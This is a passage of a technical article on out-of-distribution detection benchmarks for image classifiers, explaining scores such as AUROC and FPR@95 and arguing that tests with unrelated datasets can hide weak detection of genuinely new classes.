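# Testing out-of-distribution detection: unrelated datasets versus unknown classes at graded distances

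## What does an out-of-distribution benchmark measure?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a machine-learning model learned to tell apart. Inputs that do belong to one of those classes are in-distribution (ID). Detection is needed because an ordinary classifier picks from a fixed list of labels. A model trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle will give one of those ten labels to any image, even a picture of a teapot. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, gives the example of a food classifier that should reject selfies uploaded by its users instead of labelling them as a dish. Another of its examples is a self-driving car, which should raise an alarm and hand control to the driver when something unfamiliar appears on the road.

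A detector is the mechanism that rejects OOD images, and researchers compare detectors on benchmarks. A benchmark supplies ID test images, OOD test images and a measure of how well a detector separates them.

### Scores and thresholds

A neural network that classifies images ends in a list of raw numbers, the logits, one for each class. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

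*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Softmax probabilities add up to 100% across the known classes, leaving no probability for "none of these". The exponential also magnifies differences between logits. With three classes and logits of 2, 0 and 0, the top class gets 79%; raising the 2 to 4 increases that to 96%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute much of classifiers' high confidence on strange inputs to this fast growth. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the top digit got an average probability of 91%.

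They then used that same probability, the one the classifier gives to its most likely class, as a detection score. This maximum softmax probability (MSP) has been the field's baseline ever since. It is misleading as a level of confidence but works better as a ranking. Although noise images also got high values, a random digit had a higher MSP than a random noise image about 90% of the time.

To turn a score into a decision, the detector needs a threshold. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, write the rule as follows, with *s* for the score and τ for the threshold:

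- accept image *x* as ID if *s*(*x*) ≥ τ
- reject it as OOD if *s*(*x*) < τ

Suppose the animal-and-vehicle classifier's highest probability is 0.93 for a photograph of a dog (class "dog") and 0.48 for the teapot (class "ship"). With a threshold of 0.6, the detector accepts the dog and rejects the teapot. Many later detectors keep this rule and change only *s*. For example, they use the largest logit instead of the largest probability, or measure how far the image is from the training images in the network's internal features. Some authors flip the sign so that a high score means "unknown", which doesn't change the decisions.

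### AUROC and FPR@95, worked by hand

Accuracy is a poor measure of OOD detection. If 95 of 100 test images are known, a detector that accepts everything is 95% accurate but misses every unknown image. Accuracy also depends on the threshold, and the right threshold depends on how harmful a missed unknown is compared with a false alarm. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore adopted the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't require a threshold. It equals the probability that a random ID example scores higher than a random OOD example. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

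If five known images score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and four unknown images score 0.75, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, there are 20 pairs of one known and one unknown image. The images at 0.9 and 0.8 each score higher than all four unknowns, those at 0.7 and 0.6 each score higher than three, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two. The known image therefore scores higher in 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 16/20, or 80%. A tied pair would count as half, as the formula in the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) specifies.

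The name comes from another way to reach the same figure. Lower the threshold step by step, and record what gets through:

| Threshold | Known images accepted | Unknown images accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.8 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.7 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.6 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.4 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.2 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 4 |

If we plot the share of known images accepted against the share of unknown images accepted, with one step for each image, the area under the staircase is again 80%.

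A deployed detector uses one threshold, which corresponds to one row of this table. FPR@95 is the share of OOD examples wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID examples, so lower is better. In the example, a threshold of 0.6 accepts four of the five known images and one of the four unknown ones, which is a false-positive rate of 25% with only 80% of the known images accepted. Five images cannot give exactly 95%, so the threshold must drop to 0.4 to accept the fifth known image. At 0.4 the detector also accepts a second unknown image, which doubles the false-positive rate and gives an FPR@95 of 50%. FPR@95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring known images in a way that AUROC does not, and the two metrics can rank detectors differently.

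Papers define FPR@95 in opposite directions. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a collection of benchmarks with shared code, counts ID examples as the positives, which gives the definition above. So does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). The next version of the collection, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), counts OOD examples as the positives. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, also sets its threshold to catch 95% of the anomalies and then measures how many normal inputs raise an alarm. On the toy scores, this reversed version gives 60%, because the detector must reject everything up to 0.75 to catch all four unknowns, which also rejects three of the five known images. AUROC is the same in both directions. One practical reason to fix the threshold on ID examples is that a developer has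 plenty of them before deployment and may have no unknowns at all.

Neither AUROC nor FPR@95 depends on how common unknowns are. A detector with an FPR@95 of 20% would look respectable in many results tables. But if it runs on 1,000 images of which 10 are unknown, it rejects 8 of the unknowns and about 50 known images, so most of the images it rejects are known. Hendrycks and Gimpel were aware of this problem and also reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which changes with the mix of known and unknown examples. They also offered a rough scale for AUROC, which they called debatable, with 90% and above as excellent and 80% to 90% as good.

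### What counts as out-of-distribution

So far "unknown" has meant an image from a class outside the list, but "out-of-distribution" can be read more broadly. The literature distinguishes two ways test images can differ from training images. Semantic shift is a change in what the image shows. A clear daylight photograph of a bicycle is an example for the animal-and-vehicle classifier, which has no bicycle class. Covariate shift is a change in how the image shows it, with the class unchanged, as in a pencil sketch of a dog. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the more practical example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night.

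Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, *P*(*x*), but not the relation between input and label, *P*(*y*|*x*). Semantic shift introduces labels that the training set does not contain. Yang, Zhou and colleagues point out in their survey that a shift in the labels naturally shifts the inputs as well. Bicycles do not look like dogs, even when the camera and lighting are similar. The stricter definition of semantic shift in Wang, Vaze and Han's *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024), a change of labels with *P*(*x*) unchanged, therefore seems too idealized. A test designer can hold the source, resolution and style of the images constant, but the differences that come with the class remain.

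The benchmarks count an image as ID if its true label is on the classifier's list, and as OOD otherwise. The sketch of a dog therefore counts as ID, even though it comes from a different distribution than the training photographs. Formal definitions do not always match this practice. Zhang and colleagues propose that a distribution is OOD when almost all of its probability lies where the training distribution has almost none. Taken literally, that would make sketches of dogs OOD for a model trained only on photographs. Yet in the same paper they count blurred and restyled images of known classes as ID, because the images still show those classes.

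Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, objected that earlier tests either left out images of known classes in a changed style or treated them as OOD, which would penalise a classifier for generalising well. Their full-spectrum detection instead adds these images to the ID side of the test, where the detector should accept them. *ClusterMine* (2025) likewise describes the ideal detector as sensitive to semantic shift and robust to covariate shift.

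Whether a model should accept covariate-shifted images depends on the application, and the question is open even within medicine. The survey lists medical image classification among the exceptions where a cautious model should perhaps reject anything that departs from its training data. The full-spectrum paper, which shares three authors with the survey, includes a chest X-ray test that counts images from other hospitals as ID, because a diagnostic system should be able to handle them. Both positions are reasonable. A hospital that has never checked its model on another manufacturer's scanner may well prefer that the model reject images from it.

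Defining OOD by label also means that a detector gets no credit for catching the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier takes the blurry dog for a cat, the image is still ID, and a detector that rejects it has made an error. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky call this label-based task new-class detection and contrast it with failure detection, where an image counts as ID only if the classifier gets it right. Someone who wants a safety filter may care more about failure detection, but the standard benchmarks mostly test new-class detection.

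Open-set recognition is nearly the same task as OOD detection. Researchers train a model on *K* of the *N* classes in a dataset and test it on all *N*, and the model has to name the *K* classes correctly and flag the rest (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*). A typical split trains on six of the ten handwritten digits and keeps four as unknowns. Work labelled OOD detection has usually trained on all the classes in a dataset and taken the unknowns from other datasets. The methods carry over well between the two fields. Wang and colleagues ran detectors from each field on the other's benchmarks and found a strong correlation between the two sets of results.

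### The datasets

The same few datasets often appear in these tests. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in 20 broader groups, such as "trees" or "large carnivores". SVHN (Street View House Numbers) has digits cropped from photographs of house numbers, also at 32 by 32 pixels, with over 600,000 images according to the catalogue of the software library TensorFlow. In their survey, Yang, Zhou and colleagues use CIFAR-10 as the known data and SVHN as the unknown in their example benchmark for OOD detection.

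The larger tests use ImageNet, a collection of photographs organised by WordNet, a lexical database of English. WordNet represents each concept as a set of synonyms and arranges nouns in a hierarchy of "is a kind of" relations (Miller, 1995, *WordNet*). For example, a sugar maple is a kind of maple, a maple is a kind of tree and a tree is a kind of plant. The full ImageNet dataset, now commonly called ImageNet-21K, has 14,197,122 images in 21,841 of these concepts. Ridnik, Noy and colleagues (2021), in *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses*, warn that its classes overlap, because each image has only one label and annotators did not always choose the most specific one. A picture of a chair may be labelled "chair" or "furniture".

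ImageNet-1K is the subset of ImageNet used to train most image classifiers, with 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) chose the classes so that none is an ancestor of another in the ImageNet hierarchy (*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). The other 20,000 or so ImageNet concepts are possible unknowns for an ImageNet-1K classifier, although many are broader or narrower versions of its classes.

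Whether an image is OOD depends on what the classifier learned. SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, is OOD for a model of animals and vehicles. In one of the full-spectrum benchmarks, however, the training data are handwritten digits, and SVHN counts as ID because it shows the same digits in a new style.

### A score for a detector and a set of unknowns

AUROC and FPR@95 both compare a detector's scores on known and unknown images, so they depend on the images as well as the detector. If we replace the unknown image that scored 0.75 in the toy example with an easier one that scores 0.1, and keep the classifier, detector and known images the same, 19 of the 20 pairs are ranked correctly. The AUROC rises from 80% to 95%, and the FPR@95 falls from 50% to 25%. Results in real tests also vary with the choice of unknown images, though less. With MSP on CIFAR-10 classifiers, Wang and colleagues measured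 AUROCs from 90.8% to 95.5% across six OOD datasets. An AUROC quoted without its OOD dataset is therefore incomplete.

The label-based definition puts few limits on which images a benchmark can use as unknowns. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, the automobile class includes sedans and SUVs, the truck class includes only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks. CIFAR-100 has a pickup-truck class. Under this definition, pickup trucks and house numbers are therefore equally OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and a benchmark may use either.

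## Why did an unrelated dataset become the usual test?

The custom of taking unknown images from another dataset goes back to the paper that introduced the MSP baseline. Hendrycks and Gimpel wanted to test MSP in vision, language and speech, so they needed unknown examples for each. They used two test designs that are still common today. In a cross-dataset test, the ID and OOD examples come from different datasets. In a held-out-class test, as in open-set recognition, researchers remove some classes from the training dataset and use them as the unknowns.

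### Two designs in one paper

Hendrycks and Gimpel's image tests all used other datasets or random noise as the unknowns. For the CIFAR classifiers, the realistic unknowns came from SUN, a dataset of 397 kinds of scene. For MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits, they used handwritten characters, printed characters from notMNIST, and CIFAR-10 images converted to black and white.

To test classifiers that sort texts by subject, they held out classes instead. They trained a classifier on 15 of the 20 subjects in a collection of newsgroup posts and used the other five as unknowns. They also held out subjects from two collections of Reuters news stories.

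| Known classes | Unknown examples | Design | AUROC of MSP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | SUN scenes | Cross-dataset | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN scenes | Cross-dataset | 91% |
| MNIST digits | notMNIST characters | Cross-dataset | 85% |
| 15 newsgroup subjects | 5 other newsgroup subjects | Held-out-class | 75% |
| 6 Reuters subjects | 2 other Reuters subjects | Held-out-class | 92% |
| 40 Reuters subjects | 12 other Reuters subjects | Held-out-class | 95% |

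A test with held-out classes can be hard, but the gap between 95% for SUN and 75% for the newsgroups doesn't show that it always is. The larger Reuters test also held out classes, and its AUROC was as high as that of CIFAR-10 against SUN. The classifiers differed too, with a deep network for CIFAR and a linear model for the newsgroups, so the test design may not explain the whole gap.

The paper also has cross-dataset tests for text. A classifier trained to tell positive from negative IMDB film reviews detected product reviews with an AUROC of 95% and snippets by professional film critics with an AUROC of 94%. Critics' snippets can also be positive or negative, so under the label-based definition that benchmarks now use, they would be ID examples with covariate shift. Hendrycks and Gimpel were asking more broadly whether an example comes from a different distribution than the training data.

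They knew that the choice of unknowns affects the result. They tested a grammar tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* on tweets and blog posts. MSP reached 80% on the tweets but only 61% on the blog posts, which they marked as unusually close to the training data.

### From CIFAR to ImageNet

Vision researchers mostly copied the cross-dataset design. An influential early example is *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), which introduced a detector called ODIN. ODIN divides the logits by a large constant before the softmax and slightly changes each image to raise its top probability. Both steps tend to widen the gap in top probability between known and unknown images.

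Liang and colleagues adopted Hendrycks and Gimpel's setting and extended the list of unknowns for CIFAR classifiers to seven sets:

- TinyImageNet, with images from 200 ImageNet classes, in one version cropped to 32 by 32 pixels and another shrunk to that size
- LSUN, with ten kinds of scene, in the same two versions
- iSUN, a subset of SUN, shrunk
- two kinds of random noise

On cropped TinyImageNet images, ODIN reduced the FPR@95 of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 34.7% to 4.3%, the result that the paper's abstract quotes.

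In the same paper, Liang and colleagues also tested ODIN on held-out classes, randomly splitting CIFAR-100 into 80 classes for training and 20 for testing. With one of their networks, ODIN raised the AUROC from 83.4% to 96.2% on cropped TinyImageNet, but only from 76.6% to 77.8% on the 20 held-out classes. They called the held-out-class test an "extreme scenario", discussed it among the extensions and put the full numbers in an appendix. So vision researchers had both designs available in 2017, but the cross-dataset results got the attention.

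Four years later, Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, objected to the small scale of these tests. Real systems work with larger images and many more categories, and MSP got much worse as the number of classes grew. On subsets of ImageNet-1K, its FPR@95 rose from 17% with 50 classes to 77% with all 1,000. They kept the cross-dataset design and built a larger version of it, with ImageNet-1K as the known data and four sources of unknowns:

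- iNaturalist: 10,000 photographs from 110 classes of plant
- SUN: 10,000 images of 50 nature-related scenes, such as forests and icebergs
- Places: 10,000 images from 50 categories of another scene dataset
- Textures: all 5,640 images in a dataset of surface patterns

This suite became popular and carried over to detectors built on vision-language models, which match an image against class names and need no training on the known classes. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) describes these four datasets as the traditional way to define distant unknowns for ImageNet.

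### Why researchers kept doing it

Some of the reasons for the custom are in the papers, while others have to be inferred from what researchers did.

The reason researchers state most clearly is that a cross-dataset test works with existing classifiers. Zhang and colleagues left the ImageNet training set unmodified in OpenOOD v1.5 so that "any pre-trained models can be directly evaluated". In the first version of OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues likewise explained that OOD benchmarks keep the training dataset whole, whereas splitting CIFAR-10 produces a classifier for a non-standard set of classes. Testing with held-out classes requires training a new network for every split. For example, *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 21 detectors across 56 versions of the same ImageNet network. A held-out-class version of that study would require training all 56 on fewer classes.

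An unrelated dataset also suits detectors such as ODIN, which works on a finished network without retraining. Liang and colleagues present this as a main advantage of the method, and a test that required retraining would fit it poorly. Zhang and colleagues argue that splitting a dataset leaves fewer known and unknown classes, which makes the test less representative of real use.

An unrelated dataset also needs almost no labeling. A dataset of house numbers contains no frogs, so nobody has to check it for them. Researchers rarely state this reason, although Zhang and colleagues call using other datasets the "simplest practice". Broader datasets take more work. SUN and ImageNet-1K share some categories, so Huang and Li picked their 50 scenes by hand. Yang and colleagues removed 1,207 TinyImageNet images from their CIFAR-10 benchmark because they showed CIFAR-10 classes. Such checks can miss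 overlaps, and De la Jara and colleagues found a photograph that is in both Places and ImageNet.

Comparability is a reason to keep using a shared suite once there is one, but it doesn't favour unrelated datasets over held-out classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered their tests as standard tasks, and Liang and colleagues could compare ODIN with MSP directly because they followed the same setting. But Hendrycks and Gimpel also wrote that later work need not keep their exact datasets and could choose a variety of its own, and researchers did so. When Zhang and colleagues charted the datasets in more than 100 papers from major conferences, they found no consistent pattern. Papers on open-set recognition, which usually hold out classes, were more consistent.

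Another argument is that unknown inputs are unlimited. Liang and colleagues wrote that there can be infinitely many OOD examples, and Huang and Li that nobody can define and anticipate all anomalies in advance. Neither paper uses this to defend its choice of test images, and Liang and colleagues were arguing against training a network on examples of unknowns. No sample can cover every unknown input, but some samples are much closer than others to what a particular system will encounter. The choice of test set therefore seems to be only partly a convention, though the argument makes it easy to conclude that house numbers are as good as any other set.

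The best argument for testing with an unrelated dataset is that classifiers do receive irrelevant inputs in use. The survey by Yang and colleagues gives the example of a food classifier that receives selfies. Liang and colleagues also note that whoever deploys a network often has very little control over its inputs. This justifies including unrelated images in a test, but not leaving out related ones.

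The way early papers set up the problem may also have encouraged this choice, though this is an inference. Liang and colleagues define the task with two distributions, one for known images and one for unknown images, and ask which of them an image came from. A second dataset is the obvious stand-in for the second distribution. Many datasets were also available, though they were built for a different purpose. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) lists seven datasets that researchers commonly use as known data, including both CIFAR datasets and ImageNet-1K. All seven were designed for image classification, not OOD detection.

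There are also exceptions to this custom within vision. According to Krumpl and colleagues, researchers working on fine distinctions, such as those between bird species or aircraft models, commonly hold out classes instead of using an unrelated dataset.

### Several datasets, in two groups

*One Model, Many Behaviors* describes the typical evaluation as one ID dataset and several OOD datasets that share no classes with it. Papers often report the average across the OOD datasets. A single pair of datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN, is a simplified example of this setup.

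An average over several datasets is harder to game than a result on one favourable pair, but it can hide large differences between datasets. Huang and Li's detector, MOS, had an average AUROC of 90.1% on their four datasets. The next best was KL Matching, which compares an image's class probabilities with a typical profile for each class, at 83.8%. On Textures, however, KL Matching scored 87.1% and MOS 81.2%.

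OpenOOD made the mix of unknowns more systematic by dividing the datasets into near-OOD and far-OOD. In the first version, Yang and colleagues defined near-OOD datasets as differing from the ID data only by semantic shift, while far-OOD datasets also have obvious covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues revised the groups for version 1.5:

| Known data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
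| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 classes that are in the full ImageNet but not in ImageNet-1K. NINCO has 5,879 images that its makers selected by hand, and OpenImage-O comes from the large Open Images collection.

The near-OOD tests still use a separate dataset, but some come close to holding out classes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both subsets of the Tiny Images collection, so CIFAR-100 can be used to test a CIFAR-10 classifier on new classes in much the same style, without retraining it. Zhang and colleagues included a dataset from the same source as the known data in every near-OOD group. They also observed that most of the OOD datasets in earlier papers belong in their far-OOD groups.

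The meaning of "near" varies between rows of the table. For the CIFAR benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues grouped the datasets by content, counting pictures of objects as near and digits, textures and scenes as far. They found this distinction ambiguous for ImageNet-1K because it has so many kinds of class, so they grouped its OOD datasets by how well detectors did on them. As a result, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O are now in the far-OOD group for ImageNet, though they were outside it in the first version.

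For an ImageNet-1K classifier, MSP has an AUROC of 76.0% on the near-OOD group and 85.2% on the far-OOD group, but some gap is guaranteed because the more difficult datasets were labeled near. On CIFAR-100, where the groups were based on content, MSP did slightly better on the near-OOD datasets (80.3%) than on the far-OOD ones (77.8%).

The near and far groups are now in common use. De la Jara and colleagues chose OpenOOD v1.5 over the traditional suite partly because it separates the two, and *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) adopts the same groups as the standard benchmark.

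### A plant-disease test with cars in it

Outside the standard benchmarks, people who build a new test still tend to use familiar datasets. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) set out to test detectors under more realistic conditions than CIFAR offers. The known data are 15,675 photographs of apple leaves in five classes: healthy, scab, rust, powdery mildew and frog-eye leaf spot. The unknowns come from existing datasets, with Stanford Cars and Textures as far-OOD data and Flowers102, a dataset of flower species, as near-OOD data.

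| Detector | Stanford Cars | Textures | Flowers102 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |

These are AUROCs. Energy fine-tuning computes its score from all the logits instead of only the top probability, and also trains the network further on 1,600 unrelated images as examples of unknowns. It greatly improved the results on all three datasets.

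Taken at face value, the MSP figures for cars and flowers are worse than guessing, since the classifier was usually more confident about a flower than about an apple leaf. The flowers figure may be wrong, though, because Shah's text gives 0.58 and the results table gives 0.415. These add up to almost exactly one, so one of them may have been calculated with the score reversed, but MSP was of little use here either way.

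Shah expected cars to be the easiest unknowns to detect, but for most methods they were about as hard as flowers. This result is useful, and only a test with unrelated images could produce it. Cars are also a fair stand-in for the non-plant objects that Shah expects such a system to encounter.

But Shah also expects leaves from other crops, and none of the three datasets is a collection of those. The study also doesn't include an apple disease that the classifier hasn't learned, which is arguably the most important unknown for a grower. Shah trained the five-class model for this study and could have left out powdery mildew, with its 1,184 images, and used it as the unknown, so the usual objection that this requires retraining doesn't apply. A detector that rejects cars and flowers might still accept a leaf with an unfamiliar disease, and the classifier might then label it as scab.

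## What can a high score on an unrelated dataset hide?

If a detector for an apple-leaf classifier rejects photographs of cars, it may be responding to the cars, to the roads behind them or to how the files were resized. The AUROC is the same in each case. In *Detecting semantic anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville (2019) object to the usual benchmarks because of this ambiguity.

### The objection

Their argument has four steps:

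1. Two datasets from different sources differ in many ways at once. They show different subjects, but they also differ in how people collected the images and in resolution, cameras and compression.
2. A detector can separate the datasets using any of these differences, and the score doesn't record which one it used.
3. In real use, an object classifier should keep working when the camera or the compression changes. Only a new kind of object should trigger a rejection.
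4. A detector can therefore get a high score by responding to differences that it ought to ignore in use, so the score need not measure how well it detects new classes.

The first two steps are hard to dispute for house numbers or scenes, which look nothing like CIFAR-10. Ahmed and Courville's concern also applies to TinyImageNet, even though it seems a fairer choice because it too shows objects. They cite earlier work showing that every image collection has its own quirks, and they suspect that detectors may only be getting better at recognising those quirks.

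Which differences matter depends on the task. One of their examples is an image of a kitchen with a bed in the middle. A scene classifier should flag it as unusual, but an object classifier should simply recognise the bed.

The third step is the most controversial. Some recent papers, such as *COOkeD* (2025), which introduces an ensemble detector, accept it as part of the task's definition. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) objects that covariate shift ranges from harmless corruption to artefacts that make the task impossible. If a photograph is so blurred that nobody could tell whether it shows a cat or a dog, rejecting it is sensible even though its true label is one of the known classes.

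This is a good reason not to treat every response to covariate shift as an error. But the cross-dataset score still mixes the two kinds of shift, so it isn't a good measure of new-class detection.

### A detector that only looks at pixel values

Ahmed and Courville built a detector without a classifier to show how little some benchmarks require. They fitted a mixture of three Gaussians (bell curves) to the pixel values of CIFAR-10 images in each colour channel, and treated an image as unknown if its pixel values were unlikely under this model. The model contains no information about objects or classes. They tested the detector on five of the datasets that Liang and colleagues used for ODIN, and then on CIFAR-10 itself, holding out one class at a time.

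They measured average precision instead of AUROC. Precision is the share of rejected images that are unknown, and average precision is its average over all thresholds, weighted by how many additional unknowns are rejected at each threshold. Random guessing gives an average precision equal to the share of unknowns in the test. That is 10% when one of CIFAR-10's ten equally large classes is held out, and about 50% when the test has equal numbers of known and unknown images.

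| Unknown images | Average precision of the pixel model |
| --- | --- |
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 96.8% |
| TinyImageNet, shrunk | 99.0% |
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 58.1% |
| LSUN scenes, shrunk | 99.8% |
| iSUN scenes, shrunk | 99.2% |
| One CIFAR-10 class held out, average of ten tests | 11.2% |

The pixel model was competitive with published detectors on four of the five unrelated sets, but barely better than guessing on held-out classes. MSP and ODIN did much better on the held-out classes, with mean average precision of 34.9% and 36.6%, so a classifier captures something that pixel statistics miss. Those scores are still low, though, and they vary a lot by class. MSP's average precision was 49% when the unknown class was deer and only 14% when it was automobiles.

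Cropped LSUN is the exception. Many of these crops are patches of nearly uniform colour. Their pixel values stay close to the CIFAR-10 average, so the model assigns them high likelihood even though they look nothing like CIFAR-10 images. Ahmed and Courville then tried an even cruder rule, which measures how much edge an image contains, and it reached about 87.5%. The pixel model scored 58.1% when the scenes were cropped and 99.8% when they were shrunk instead. This choice in preparing the files changed the result from poor to almost perfect, although the content also differs because shrinking keeps the whole scene while cropping keeps only a patch.

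These results show that a detector *can* do well on these sets without any information about classes. Determining whether MSP or ODIN actually works that way requires an experiment on the detectors themselves.

Ahmed and Courville recommended testing on held-out classes instead, since the known and unknown images then come from the same collection. They warned that this doesn't remove every shortcut. In ImageNet, ringneck snakes are small and usually appear in someone's hand, and race cars are usually on a racetrack, so a detector could rely on the hand or the track. They therefore prefer to hold out each class in turn, because a single split might favour detectors that exploit such cues.

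### ImageNet-OOD: new classes from the same source

Four years later, Yang and colleagues tested the detectors directly in the ImageNet-OOD study. They wanted images from classes outside ImageNet-1K that otherwise differed from it as little as possible, so they took them from ImageNet-21K, whose images were collected by the same procedure.

To build the dataset, Yang and colleagues removed the ImageNet-1K classes and everything above or below them in WordNet. They removed all organisms because WordNet handles them inconsistently. For example, it doesn't list "herbivore" as a broader term for "cattle". They also removed classes that a classifier might reasonably treat as part of a known category. A network trained only on dogs and vehicles may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, which makes it unclear whether a cat is new. Finally, they spent 20 hours choosing classes that people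 can tell apart from the known ones, which excluded pairs such as viola and violin, and another six hours reviewing images. The finished dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes. Since it contains no organisms, it can't show how well a detector handles an unfamiliar animal or plant.

They ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. Four of the detectors use the logits:

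- MSP
- Max-Logit, the largest logit
- Energy, which combines all the logits
- Max-Cosine, a variant of Max-Logit

The other five use the network's internal features. KNN and Mahalanobis measure distance from the training images, ViM combines the features with the logits, and ReAct and ASH-B alter the features before computing a score.

The table gives average AUROCs. The known images are ordinary ImageNet-1K photographs in the first two columns of results and come from ImageNet-R in the last. ImageNet-R is a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 ImageNet-1K classes.

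| Detector | ImageNet-1K vs OpenImage-O | ImageNet-1K vs ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R vs ImageNet-OOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% |
| Max-Logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 36.3% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% | 35.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% | 37.8% |
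| KNN | 76.0% | 59.3% | 36.9% |

On OpenImage-O, which comes from a different collection, ASH-B beats MSP by 5.5 points and ViM beats MSP by 4.3. On ImageNet-OOD, no detector beats MSP by even one point. Yang and colleagues looked at the images on which the detectors disagreed most and found that ViM tends to reject images that resemble textures and ASH-B those that resemble text. OpenImage-O seems to have more of both kinds than ImageNet-OOD.

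The last column is worse, with every figure below 50%. All nine detectors were therefore more likely to reject a rendition of a known class than a photograph of an unknown one. MSP was close to chance, and most of the newer detectors were well below it. ASH-B did best of the newer detectors. In the full-spectrum ImageNet tests of *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), another version of ASH did best among the methods that alter a network's features.

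Yang and colleagues picked ImageNet-OOD's classes from the WordNet siblings of known classes, such as "oven" and "coffee maker" for "microwave". These classes may therefore also be closer in meaning to the known ones than OpenImage-O's are. This possibility weakens the comparison between the two datasets, because the closeness could explain part of the lost advantage.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by the images' distance from the nearest ImageNet-1K image, measured with a separate network that had learned from other images without labels. At similar distances, Energy, ViM and ReAct separated ImageNet-R from the ordinary photographs more easily than they separated ImageNet-OOD. Closeness in meaning can't explain this result, because the ImageNet-R images show known classes and so are as close in meaning as possible.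 For MSP, the difference between the two sets was not statistically significant.

The problem is clearer when we set each detector's threshold to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD. MSP and Max-Logit then each discard about 18% of the ordinary ImageNet photographs that the classifier gets right. On ImageNet-R, which includes drawings and toys, MSP discards 42% of the images the classifier gets right and Max-Logit discards 59%. ViM, which someone might choose for its OpenImage-O score, discards 69%.

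Yang and colleagues also tried the detectors on networks with random weights. Such a network hasn't learned any classes, so the detectors should do no better or worse than guessing. That was the result on ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors tended to reject blurred images and accept noisy ones, so covariate shift can move these scores even when the network has learned no classes. I wouldn't use this check to explain the table, because with random networks the detectors tended to accept ImageNet-R images, which scored as unknown with trained networks.

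Even Max-Logit's 0.7-point gain on ImageNet-OOD is less useful than it appears. Yang and colleagues split the known images by whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. Max-Logit was slightly worse than MSP at telling correctly labelled images from unknowns (86.3% against 86.9%), but better at telling mislabelled images from unknowns (61.8% against 54.7%). So the gain came from accepting more of the classifier's mistakes, which raises the score for new-class detection but lowers it for failure detection.

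This is good evidence that much of the newer detectors' advantage came from covariate shift, at least for convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. This may not hold everywhere, and a later benchmark that increases the shift in steps gave a different result for covariate shift.

### Tuning on the unknowns in the test

A cross-dataset score can also be too high because researchers tuned the detector on the same unknown dataset they used to test it. Many detectors have settings that researchers must choose. ODIN has two, the constant that divides the logits and the size of the change to each image. If researchers choose these settings using SVHN images and then report the result on SVHN, they have adapted the detector to unknowns it is supposed to detect without preparation. Reporting AUROC doesn't prevent this, because the settings affect how the images rank. Ahmed and Courville criticised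 ODIN and another method for using settings chosen separately for each unknown dataset, and used one fixed pair of ODIN settings in all their own tests.
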